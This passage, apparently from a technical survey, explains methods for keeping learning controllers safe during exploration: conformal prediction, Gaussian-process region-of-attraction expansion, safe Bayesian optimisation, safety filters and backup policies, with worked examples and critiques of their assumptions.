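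If the system itself is random, the certificate has a failure probability p over the noise, in addition to the β from the data. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) builds barrier certificates from sampled disturbances for systems whose dynamics are otherwise known. According to its review of earlier work, previous scenario methods for stochastic systems required Lipschitz constants.

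### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes any trained model and measures its prediction error on new data. The designer runs N trajectories that were not used in training and scores each one, for example by the largest distance between the predicted and actual states at any step. The error margin q is the k-th smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 trajectories and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. The error on the next trajectory then stays within q at every step with probability at least 1 − α, and a safety filter can use q as its error bound.

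The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the trajectories does not depend on their order. If the 99 calibration trajectories and the new one are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 90%. Independent runs of one fixed policy are exchangeable, as *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) notes for its own test trajectories. The proof does not require an accurate predictor, but an inaccurate one produces a large q.

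If the designer scored single transitions instead of whole trajectories, each step would stay within q with probability 90%. If the errors were also independent, only about one 100-step trajectory in 38,000 would stay within q at every step. Small values of α require a lot of data. At α = 10⁻⁶, the method needs at least 999,999 trajectories, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of scores and the margin is infinite.

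The same idea can correct a learned certificate directly. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a network whose output is meant to be positive at safe states. Since the network makes errors, the method keeps only states whose output exceeds a threshold, chosen so that, with confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the remaining states is unsafe. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) cautions that such checks limit how often violations occur over a distribution and need not cover the worst case. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a calibrated set can differ greatly from the full set of reachable states. For example, if 5% of trajectories turn left at a fork, a set calibrated to contain 90% of them may leave out the whole left branch.

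### When the policy changes after calibration

A learning agent breaks exchangeability every time it updates its policy, because the next trajectory comes from a different policy than the calibration trajectories did. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a car that plans its path around a pedestrian. The pedestrian moves away from the car, which the predictor ignores. They wanted the predicted tube to contain the pedestrian's path 90% of the time and ran 1,000 trajectories per policy. With a margin from a single calibration, the share of paths inside the tube fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating after each update was not enough either, since each new margin described the pedestrian's response to the previous policy, and coverage in the early rounds was again close to zero. (A path outside the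 tube is not necessarily a collision, but the guarantee no longer excludes one.)

Their repair adds a term to the margin before each update:

new margin = q + B · (size of the policy change),

where B bounds how far the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the car's actions. Coverage then stayed at the target while the margin shrank from a cautious starting value to about 0.78. But B comes from Lipschitz constants for the car and the pedestrian, so the method now needs the kind of knowledge that conformal prediction had seemed to make unnecessary. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also allow an estimate of B from data, which can be too low for the same reason as an estimate of L. And the method needs a first policy with a margin already known to be safe.

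The effect of an update depends on how strongly the surroundings react to it. In a second test with five other drones and 200 trajectories per round, the agent's updates hardly changed the other drones' behaviour, and coverage did not collapse even without the extra term. The guarantee for each round holds with 95% confidence, which permits a 5% chance of failure. Over 20 rounds these chances add up to 100%, so a long training run would need much higher confidence in each round.

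*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses conformal intervals inside the training loop of a reinforcement learning agent. Adaptive conformal prediction keeps adjusting the margin and does not require exchangeable data, but it limits only the average error over time, much like Overman and Bayati's adjustment of λ.

### When the agent chooses its own data

During a warm-up period, the agent's policy determines which states it visits, and its earlier observations shape that policy. The three methods handle this dependence very differently.

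| Method | Guarantee | If the agent chooses its data | If the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering | Every state in the covered region | Still valid | Old transitions remain usable if they cover the actions too |
| Scenario optimisation | All but a share ε of states or trajectories, with confidence 1 − β | Not valid | Needs new samples |
| Conformal prediction | The next trajectory, with probability 1 − α | Not valid | Needs new calibration and a margin for the change |

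The covering argument depends on where the data points are, not on how the agent reached them, so successive steps of one long trajectory work as well as independent samples. If the grid covers actions as well as states, the designer can check a new policy against old transitions without collecting more data. However, the agent must already have been close to every state to be certified, including those near the edge of the safe region.

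Data that the agent chooses itself can make scenario optimisation badly misleading. An agent that has learned to avoid a dangerous corner will produce thousands of transitions with no failures there, and the formula would turn them into a small ε. Some adaptive choice is harmless if fresh random samples follow it. Smith and colleagues draw a batch of states from a ball, shrink the ball if any of them fails, and repeat until a batch has no failures. They leave a proof for the whole procedure to future work, but repetition should weaken the guarantee only slightly, because M attempts give at most M chances of a misleading batch and so raise β to at most Mβ. The procedure still requires starting the system from randomly drawn states, which is easy in a simulator, but a robot would first have to reach them. For the same reason, Samari and colleagues consider grid sampling mainly suited to simulators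 too.

Other assumptions can replace independent samples. If the designer knows that the dynamics are linear with n state variables and m inputs, a single noise-free trajectory of n + m steps can be enough to determine them exactly, provided the inputs vary enough. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (Lavaei, 2025) builds barrier certificates for stochastic systems from trajectories whose steps depend on one another, although the method still repeats the experiment several times. Covering is the only one of the three methods whose proof holds without changes when the dynamics are nonlinear and the agent gathers data as it goes, and that proof depends entirely on L. Gaussian-process confidence intervals also remain valid when the agent chooses its own data, but they replace L with a different assumption about how smooth the dynamics are.

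## Enlarging a region of attraction with data gathered inside it

A designer who knows little about the dynamics can certify only a small region, and an agent confined to it sees little of its environment. But measurements from inside the region may show that the dynamics are less dangerous than the worst case. The designer can then certify a larger region, which gives the agent new states to measure. In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues gave an algorithm for doing this with a fixed policy. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) extended it to a policy that improves as the data come in.

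### One unknown coefficient

Take the cubic system again, but with an unknown coefficient:

dx/dt = −x + θx³.

The true θ is 1, and the designer knows only that it lies between 1 and 4. With V = x²,

V̇ = −2x²(1 − θx²),

which is negative when 0 < |x| < 1/√θ. The certificate has to hold for every θ that is still possible. The worst is 4, so the designer can certify |x| < 0.5, half of the true region.

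The agent goes to x = 0.4 and measures dx/dt with an error of at most 0.02. Since x³ is 0.064 there, the estimate of θ is off by at most 0.02/0.064 ≈ 0.31. If the measurement is 0.02 too high, the estimate is about 1.31 and the upper limit on θ is about 1.62. Even in this worst case, the certified region grows to |x| < 0.78. The agent can then go to x = 0.75, where x³ is 0.42 and the same measurement error shifts the estimate by only 0.05. After this second measurement, the worst-case radius is about 0.96, so the agent has recovered nearly the whole region. It took each measurement inside the region that was already certified at the time.

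The example makes the method look better than it usually is, because the designer knew the shape of the unknown term. One measurement therefore gave information about every state, even those on the other side of the origin. Suppose instead that the designer knows only that dx/dt = −x + g(x), that |x| < 0.5 is safe, and that the slope of g is at most 3 between −1 and 1. After the measurement at 0.4, g(0.4) could be as high as 0.104, so for larger x

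g(x) ≤ 0.104 + 3(x − 0.4).

V falls as long as g(x) < x, and this bound guarantees that inequality only up to x = 0.55. The agent needs three more measurements, at 0.54, 0.71 and 0.86, to extend the guarantee to x = 0.95, and then has to do the same for negative x.

The result depends strongly on the slope bound. If the designer uses 6 instead of 3, the measurement at 0.4 does not enlarge the certified set. If the designer uses 1, which is too low, the upper bound on g stays below x however large x gets. The designer would then certify every positive x, although the system goes to infinity from any state above 1.

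### Gaussian processes

Both algorithms model the unknown part of the dynamics as a Gaussian process, which treats the values of a function at any finite set of states as jointly Gaussian random variables. The designer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x′ and usually shrinks as the two states move apart. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the measured states, k(x) the vector of kernel values between x and those states, y the measurements and s² the variance of the measurement noise. The prediction at x then has mean and variance

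μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y,
σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(x).

For example, if the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²) with ℓ = 0.2 and s = 0.1, σ is 1 everywhere before any measurement. One measurement lowers it to 0.1 at the measured state and to 0.80 at a distance of 0.2, and barely changes it at a distance of 0.6. So the agent learns mostly about nearby states, as it did with the slope bound.

A certificate needs a band around μ that contains the actual dynamics. These are one fixed function, and there is no reason to think that nature drew them at random from the designer's Gaussian process. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a theorem from earlier work for this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction error is at most β_n σ_n for every state, every action and every number of measurements n at once, where

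β_n = B + 4s√(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here γ_n limits how much information n measurements can provide about the function, and B is an upper bound on the size of the model error, measured by its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS norm). For a function built by adding up kernel bumps, α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + …, this norm is the square root of the sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs. If k(x, x) = 1, a single bump has a norm equal to its height. Functions that vary quickly compared with the kernel have large norms.

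Because the band holds for all states and all n together, the agent may choose its own data.

### Expanding the region for a fixed policy

The 2016 algorithm works in continuous time. Let f be the known model under the policy and g its unknown error, so that V̇ = ∇V · (f + g). The Gaussian process for g gives an upper bound on V̇ at each state, equal to the predicted V̇ plus a margin proportional to σ and to the size of ∇V. The algorithm certifies the largest level set in which this upper bound is below −Lτ at every point of a grid with spacing τ. Lτ is the margin from the covering argument. The agent then takes a measurement at the state in the certified set where σ is largest, updates the Gaussian process and repeats.

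Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover from angles beyond 30°. Their starting model was linear, ignored friction and used a mass of 0.10 kg instead of 0.15 kg. The region of attraction computed from that model was larger than the true one, so an agent that relied on it could have let the pendulum fall. The algorithm started from a safe set of angles up to 5° and speeds up to 10° per second, and after 100 measurements its estimate of the region was still inside the true one.

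### Improving the policy at the same time

The 2017 algorithm works in discrete time and starts from a policy that the designer knows to be safe near the resting state. Each round has five steps:

1. For each state x and action a, compute an upper bound U(x, a) on V at the next state. This is V at the predicted next state plus L_V β_n σ_n(x, a), where L_V limits how fast V can change.
2. Find the policy with the largest level c such that, at every grid state with V(x) ≤ c, the policy's action gives U < V(x) − Lτ. The set V ≤ c is the new certified set.
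3. List every state in that set together with every action for which U(x, a) ≤ c. From these pairs the next state is still in the certified set.
4. Choose the pair on this list for which the next value of V is most uncertain. Use the current policy to get to the state, then take the action.
5. Update the Gaussian process with the result and start again.

The policy has to lower V at every step, but an exploratory action may raise it as long as the agent stays in the certified set. If that set is V ≤ 1 and the agent is at a state where V = 0.3, it may try an action that could raise V to 0.9, because the policy can bring it back from there. The agent can therefore learn about actions its current policy would never take.

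As in the covering argument, the test in step 2 fails close to the resting state. The theoretical version of the algorithm handles this by counting the initial policy's actions in the initial safe set as safe from the start. It also keeps the tightest bound found so far for each pair, so a pair does not lose its safe status when a later estimate fluctuates.

### What the theorem guarantees

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the following hold jointly with probability at least 1 − δ:

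- In every round, the certified set lies inside the true region of attraction of the current policy.
- Every exploratory action that the algorithm allows leads to a state in that region.
- After a finite number of measurements, the agent can safely try every state–action pair that an oracle with accuracy ε could have reached. It never classifies as safe a pair that an oracle with perfect accuracy could not have reached.

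The oracle is an idealized benchmark that starts from the same initial set as the agent, is given the Lipschitz constants and always finds the best allowed policy. It measures the next value of V to within ε for each state–action pair it tries, but it may only try pairs that it has already proved safe. The third guarantee therefore does not ensure that the agent finds the whole region of attraction. In the slope-bound version of the cubic example, expansion stops near x = 0.98, where the gap between x and g(x) is no larger than the 0.04 uncertainty that measurement error can leave. If V is badly shaped, both the oracle and the agent can stop much earlier.

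Expansion can stall because a larger certified set requires a better model, which in turn requires data from a larger set. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) treats this mutual dependence as the central problem and proposes a method that searches for the largest safe set and the most accurate model together.

The number of measurements in the theorem can be very large. It is the smallest n for which n/(β_n²γ_n) exceeds a constant times the number of state-action pairs on the grid that the oracle could reach, divided by ε². Halving ε therefore takes more than four times as many measurements, because β_n and γ_n also grow with n. With 100 grid values for each of two state variables and one action, there are up to a million pairs, so n could easily be in the millions. The proof also assumes that the agent can reach any state in the certified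 set. The practical version of the algorithm keeps the safety guarantee but not this exploration guarantee.

### What the designer has to know

Berkenkamp and colleagues write, "In general, this kind of safe learning is impossible without further assumptions." In a discontinuous system, a slight change in the policy could change the behaviour completely. To expand the set, the agent also has to draw conclusions about states it has never visited, and only an assumption about the dynamics can justify that. The theorem applies to deterministic systems and relies on all of the following assumptions.

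| What the designer supplies | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the policies and V | Extending the check from grid points to the states between them |
| A kernel, and a bound B on the RKHS norm of the model error | Making the confidence band valid |
| Full observation of the state, and a bound on measurement noise | Learning from each transition |
| An initial policy, and a small set in which it is safe | Collecting the first data |
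| A Lyapunov function V | Fixing the shape of every certified set |

An initial policy is often available in engineering, because most models are accurate near the state they were built for. Outside engineering, finding one may be a serious obstacle. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists this as one of two practical bottlenecks of the approach. The other is the extra caution that comes from Lipschitz bounds, grids and uncertainty margins. For V, the designer can try the energy of a mechanical system or the expected total cost of a policy. If every step away from rest has a positive cost, the undiscounted total falls by that cost at each step. A poor choice of V makes the certified set smaller but not unsafe, since the algorithm checks that V decreases. Setting B too low can make the certificate false, as a slope bound of 1 did for the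 cubic system.

### The pendulum that did not fall

The 2017 experiment also used a simulated inverted pendulum, whose state was its angle and angular velocity and whose motor was too weak to keep it from falling beyond a certain angle. The starting model again had too low a mass and no friction, so the optimal policy for that model pushed too weakly and was safe only in a small region. Berkenkamp and colleagues trained a neural network policy with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and used its estimated long-run cost as V. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and lay inside the new policy's true region of attraction, and the pendulum had never fallen. The new policy also controlled the pendulum much better than the initial one.

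They replaced the theoretical β_n with a fixed value of 2, because the theoretical intervals were too conservative for learning from so little data. With B = 10, s = 0.1, γ_n = 20 and δ = 0.01, for example, the theoretical β_n is about 12. Most of that is B, so accepting a larger δ would hardly reduce it.

As they acknowledge, a fixed β of 2 gives a high-probability guarantee for each state separately, not for all states jointly. A Gaussian variable is more than two standard deviations above its mean with probability 2.3%. If the errors at 100 states were independent, the chance that none exceeded this limit would be only about 10%. Errors at neighbouring states are strongly correlated, and V falls at many states by more than required, so the real chance of a valid certificate was probably much higher, but the experiment did not estimate it. The 2016 experiment also fixed β at 2. Both experiments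 show that the method can work on a pendulum, but neither tests the theorem, which requires a larger β.

### Learning the shape of V

With a fixed V, the certified set can only grow to the largest level set that V allows. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, train V so that its level sets take on the shape of the region of attraction. Their candidate is V(x) = |φ(x)|², where φ is a neural network that outputs zero only at the resting state. To ensure this, they use weight matrices that never map a nonzero vector to zero and activation functions, such as tanh, that are zero only at zero. As with Bechihi and Kapnopoulos's candidate, they then only have to check that V decreases.

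Training starts from a certified level set V ≤ c. The program samples states from a somewhat larger level set and simulates the system from each for a fixed number of steps. If a trajectory ends in the certified set, it will converge to rest, so its starting state is safe. The program then adjusts the network to put the safe states inside the level set and the others outside, with a heavy penalty if V rises at a safe state. Finally, it certifies the largest level set of the new V on a grid and repeats.

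On the pendulum, a network with three layers of 64 neurons certified most of the true region after 18 updates. A quadratic V and a sixth-degree sum-of-squares V both certified less. The sum-of-squares comparison is not quite fair, because that method could not handle the limit on the motor's torque, so Richards and colleagues computed its V for a pendulum without that limit. They do not guarantee that the certified set converges to the true region, and the set can shrink from one update to the next.

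The method simulates states outside the certified set, which requires a model of the dynamics. An agent with unknown dynamics cannot try those states in reality, so Richards and colleagues suggest simulating them with the Gaussian process's mean prediction. This seems safe in principle, because even if the mean is wrong and training produces a badly shaped V, the check with the upper confidence bound will still reject any level set that cannot be certified. The confidence band describes the dynamics, so it remains valid for a V chosen after seeing the data. The 2017 exploration guarantee does not carry over, because its proof requires V to stay the same.

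### How often the shortcut fails

The 2017 exploration proof builds on SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm for safe Bayesian optimisation. Safe Bayesian optimisation searches for the best settings of a system, such as a robot controller's parameters, while trying only safe ones. SafeOpt starts from settings known to be safe, uses a Gaussian process to bound how well untried settings perform, and expands the safe set step by step. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several safety constraints at once.

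In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they know of replaces the theoretical β with a heuristic, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the safety guarantee. To test whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and fitted a Gaussian process to each of 10,000 noisy data sets per function. With β = 2, the confidence band failed to contain the whole function in 27% of cases on average, and the rate varied widely between functions.

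They then ran the optimisation itself 10,000 times on each function, with several ways of setting the band. The results below include LoSBO, the alternative they propose.

| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% |
| SafeOpt with the theoretical β, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% |
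| SafeOpt with the theoretical β, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SafeOpt with the theoretical β, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |

A correct bound prevented every unsafe run, but it also stopped almost a third of the runs from starting. A bound twice as high as necessary stopped more than two thirds. This explains why practitioners use β = 2, and with an average failure rate of 4%, they can do so for a long time without noticing a problem. The failure rate on the worst function matters more to someone who has to rely on the guarantee. The percentages come from one-dimensional test functions and don't carry over to the pendulum, but the pendulum experiments used the same shortcut.

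Using the theoretical formula is not enough, because someone still has to supply a bound on the RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues review the known ways of writing this norm and find none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. An engineer may know how fast a motor can accelerate, but hardly anyone knows the RKHS norm of a model error. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a shorter paper for control engineers, that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms that depend on such a bound, which the 2017 theorem also requires.

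### Proposed repairs

LoSBO, which stands for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety argument. Suppose a setting counts as safe when its performance is at least h, performance changes by at most L per unit of distance, and measurement noise is at most E. After a measurement y at x, every setting x′ with

y − E − L · |x − x′| ≥ h

is safe. The true performance at x is at least y − E, and on the way to x′ it can fall by at most L times the distance. If L and E are correct, this holds with certainty. The slope-bound calculation for the cubic system worked in the same way. The Gaussian process now only decides which safe setting to try next, so a poor choice of β can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

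LoSBO also found slightly better settings than SafeOpt in these tests. However, Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function and added 10%, which a practitioner cannot do. They also rule out estimating L from data for this purpose, since the measurements would have to be safe too. There is no proof that LoSBO explores everything it could, and they suspect that it sometimes doesn't. Still, L is a much better quantity to depend on than the RKHS norm, because it describes a rate of change that an engineer can sometimes derive from physics.

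Two papers by Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but estimate it from data. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) computes an upper bound on the norm and lets it differ between parts of the search space, which makes the method less cautious where the function is smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds statistical guarantees for the estimate and tests the method on a real inverted pendulum. Such guarantees must rest on a further assumption about the function, because measurements can miss a narrow spike, and such a spike can make the norm arbitrarily large.

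The choice of kernel causes a similar problem. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known linear model, learns the remaining dynamics with a Gaussian process and enlarges the safe set as the uncertainty shrinks. (The paper counts every state where some action lowers V as safe, but the guarantee covers only the largest level set within that region.) In one of its simulations, the unknown term was the square of a velocity. With a common smooth kernel, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 34% of the time. A rougher kernel reached 74.5%, and a quadratic kernel, which has the right shape built in, closely matched the unknown term.

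Tonini and colleagues propose widening the intervals until they cover at least 95% of a held-out set of measurements. This would catch a badly chosen kernel in the states the agent has visited. But a learning agent collects all its measurements, including the held-out ones, inside the certified set, and the decision to enlarge the set depends on the intervals outside it.

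## Safety filters and backup policies during reinforcement learning

The experiments that enlarged a region of attraction used a pendulum with two state variables. Deep reinforcement learning often deals with much larger systems, such as legged robots, and trains for millions of steps. The relevant measure for the warm-up period is how often the agent fails during those steps.

### Forbidding failures or budgeting for them

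Researchers mean two quite different things by a safety constraint. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, require that the agent never enter a failure state, with probability 1. The more common formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, gives bad events a cost c and limits the expected discounted total to a budget d:

E[ Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d.

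Like Overman and Bayati's guarantee on average loss, this permits some failures. If a collision counts as 1 and d = 0.05, one episode in 20 may include a collision even without discounting. Discounting weakens the limit further for late failures. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total, so a policy that always collides at that step is well within the limit.

### Shields for finite models

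If a model has finitely many states, an algorithm can compute exactly which actions to forbid. It starts with the set of all non-failure states, removes each state in which every action might lead out of the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The agent can stay in the remaining set forever, and a shield blocks any action that might lead out of it.

Suppose a car with a top speed of 3 is driving towards a wall. At each step, it can change its speed by at most 1, then moves forward a number of cells equal to its new speed. The first pass removes speed 2 at distance 1, and speed 3 at distances 1 and 2, because the car hits the wall on the next step even if it brakes. The second pass removes speed 3 at distance 3, because braking leads to speed 2 at distance 1. The third pass removes nothing, so the computation is finished.

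The algorithm requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The main obstacle is the number of states, since ten variables with 100 values each give 10²⁰ states. For a continuous system, the designer has to build a finite abstraction first, and the shield protects the real system only if the abstraction includes everything the real system can do.

Oh and colleagues prove a result for continuous states too. Their perfect filter changes an action only if the action might take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the agent proposes an action and the environment executes the filtered one. If training starts inside the safe set, the agent stays there whatever policies it tries. Learning algorithms that converge in ordinary environments still converge, and the best policy in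 the filtered environment, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best safe policy. They observed no safety violations during training in experiments on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark.

A perfect filter requires exact knowledge of the largest safe set. A smaller certified set still keeps the agent safe, but the best policy within it may get less reward, which is acceptable during the warm-up period.

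### Predictive filters and softened constraints

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses a predictive filter, which doesn't need an explicit formula for the safe set. At every step, the filter searches for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the one the agent proposed. The plan must stay within all limits for any model error up to a given bound, and end in a small set where a known controller can keep the system safe. The drone executes only the first action before the filter plans again.

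In one experiment, a simulated drone with 12 state variables was trained to fly a figure of eight. The position limits cut slightly into the path, so a drone that followed it perfectly would break them. Without a filter, the agent violated a limit in 82.8% of training steps, and the best penalty on violations reduced this only to 67.0%. With the filter, safe starting states and a penalty on the filter's corrections, the agent violated a limit in 0.22% of steps. The versions with filtering and safe starts also reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than standard training, although each training step took about five times as long to compute.

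Why were there any violations at all? Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the constraints, so that when no plan satisfied every limit, the filter could choose one that broke a limit slightly. As with a softened barrier condition, this gave up the guarantee. At a rate of 0.22%, the 1.1 million steps that the SafeLife agent spent without a penalty would include about 2,400 violations. (These were violations of chosen limits, most of which need not damage a drone.)

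The error bound was also a weak point because it came from measurements. In the experiments with a real drone, the largest measured error was 0.127, but the researchers attributed the high values to outliers and gave the filter a bound of 0.052. The guarantee therefore didn't cover some errors they had already measured. They trained the drone policies in simulation before flying them, and the filtered agents violated limits in 2.7% to 11.9% of training steps, depending on the correction penalty.

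A later study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), also found faster convergence for a drifting car. The filter corrected the agent heavily at first and less as training went on. Early episodes still ended prematurely because the car strayed too far from its path.

### Handing over before the budget runs out

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, work with an expected-cost budget. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy, which the designer trains in a simulator or on recorded data, and learns a better one. At each step t of an episode:

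1. The new policy proposes an action a.
2. The program adds up the discounted cost C of the episode so far.
3. It computes Q(s, a), a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking a now and following the cautious policy from then on.
4. If C + γᵗQ(s, a) < d, the agent takes action a. Otherwise the cautious policy chooses the action.

Say the budget is 5, the agent has used up 2, and γᵗ is 0.9. An action with Q = 3 brings the predicted total to 4.7, so the agent may take it. An action with Q = 4 brings it to 5.6, which is over the budget, so the cautious policy takes over.

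This works because the rule checks each action before the agent takes it. The agent must be able to take the action, hand control to the cautious policy immediately afterwards and still stay within the budget on average. If the next proposed action fails the check, the cautious policy can finish the episode at a cost that the previous check already allowed for. Until then, the agent can visit states that the cautious policy would have avoided.

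The program makes Q pessimistic by simulating the cautious policy in a learned model of the dynamics and adding λσ to the cost of every step, where σ is the model's uncertainty. As the agent gathers data, σ falls and the rule hands over control less often.

The safety theorem needs several assumptions:

- The noise is independent and Gaussian.
- The designer knows Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost, and a bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics.
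- The model's error bands contain the true dynamics in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- The cautious policy stays within the budget under every model that the designer considers possible at the start.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost then stays within the budget in every episode. Here δ covers errors in the model and the expectation is over the noise, so single episodes can go over budget even when the guarantee holds.

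A second theorem shows that the total return lost over N episodes, compared with the best policy that meets the budget, is at most a constant times Γ^(7/2)√N. Here Γ corresponds to the information limit γ_n in the Gaussian-process confidence band. The average loss per episode goes to zero if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7), which holds for very smooth kernels but not for many rougher ones.

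The RKHS bound is as hard to supply here as it was for safe Bayesian optimisation. The value of λ in the theorem is also very large:

λ = C_max · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/s,

where C_max is the largest cost per step (or the kernel's bound, if that is larger), n the number of state variables, β the width of the error band and s the standard deviation of the noise. With C_max = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and s = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add 5.9 to the predicted cost of each step, although no step can really cost more than 1. The agent would hardly ever be in control. The experiments treat λ as an adjustable setting and estimate σ from the disagreement between several neural networks, so they test the switching rule but not the theorem.

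### What SOOPER achieved

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid, a robot reaching a goal among hazards, and a race car. They trained each cautious policy on altered dynamics, then continued learning on the true ones. They compared SOOPER with three baselines that started from the same policies. SAILR is an earlier method that also switches to a backup policy, while CRPO and a primal–dual method are constrained algorithms without a safety guarantee during learning. SOOPER's highest measured cost stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and it earned about as much reward as, or more than, every baseline that also met the budget.

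These costs are averages, usually over 128 trajectories, so they don't show how many individual runs exceeded the budget. SOOPER also stayed within the budget when it learned from camera images of a cart-pole and when its cautious policy was trained on two million recorded transitions.

The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while the program chose actions 60 times per second. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the simulator-trained policy and kept the measured cost within the budget throughout. The cost of hitting a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch added almost nothing to the total. This is sensible for a toy car, but it means that the car could touch a tyre and still stay within the budget.

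The choice of backup policy also affects how quickly the agent learns. On one task, a backup policy that simply braked the robot kept the cost within the budget, but the agent learned more slowly than with a backup policy that included some prior knowledge of the task. Wendl and colleagues list constraints on particular states and learning without resets as open problems, and an agent that must avoid irreversible side effects in the real world faces both.

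### Recovery without a certificate

A backup policy can also prevent many failures without proof that it works. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) define a safe region by the height and tilt of a simulated robot's body, and the region grows during training. Inside the region, the agent learns with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Outside it, a separately trained recovery policy takes over to return the robot to an upright position.

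Falls were counted on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a plane, on the four-legged Ant, and on a model of the Unitree Go1 robot dog. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, both constrained algorithms, had a budget of 0.05 falls per episode.

| Method | Falls on HalfCheetah | Falls on Ant | Falls on Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 3,899 ± 1,573 | 37,600 ± 11,202 | 17,458 ± 1,950 |
| CPO | 17 ± 24 | 838 ± 152 | 37,364 ± 4,787 |
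| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 ± 16 | 3,586 ± 2,515 | 12,859 ± 1,649 |
| SafeExplorer | 15.3 ± 14.7 | 866 ± 718 | 830 ± 216 |

The figures are means and standard deviations over ten random seeds. PPO had 255 times as many falls as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and 43 times as many on Ant, and SafeExplorer's reward was at least as high on both. CPO had about as few falls as SafeExplorer on both tasks, but less than half its reward on Ant. On Go1, CPO ended training at 0.96 falls per episode, 19 times its budget.

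Results vary widely between seeds. On HalfCheetah the standard deviation is almost as large as the mean, and on Ant a single run could easily have a few hundred falls or well over a thousand. Someone training one robot gets a single run, which may differ greatly from the ten-run average. Even the average on Ant is one fall about every eight minutes of simulated motion.

The comparison also leaves out the falls while the recovery policies were learning: 168 on HalfCheetah, 17,723 on Ant and 5,469 on Go1. With these included, the reduction for a single training run is 21.3-fold on HalfCheetah, 2.0-fold on Ant and 2.8-fold on Go1. Much of the improvement on Ant therefore comes from moving the falls to an earlier phase. The method can still be useful, because several runs can share one recovery policy and its training can take place in a simulator.

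Recovery failed in 8.7% of interventions on Ant, compared with 0.2% on HalfCheetah. In a separate test on a two-legged walker, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as having no recovery policy. A region-of-attraction certificate would rule out such failures by proving that the recovery policy works from every state in which it takes over. But the Ant agent observes 27 quantities, and the largest neural certificate of this kind described so far covered a system with four quantities.

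### How filtering distorts learning

A filter changes the data the agent learns from. In the earlier example of an agent on a line, the filter at x = 0.8 replaced every proposal above 0 with 0. Proposals of 0.1 and 2 therefore earn the same reward, and the agent has no reason to prefer the milder one. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) explains that this can bias value estimates. If the learning algorithm differentiates through the executed action, a hard override also blocks the gradient. The paper proposes combining the learned and safe policies smoothly.

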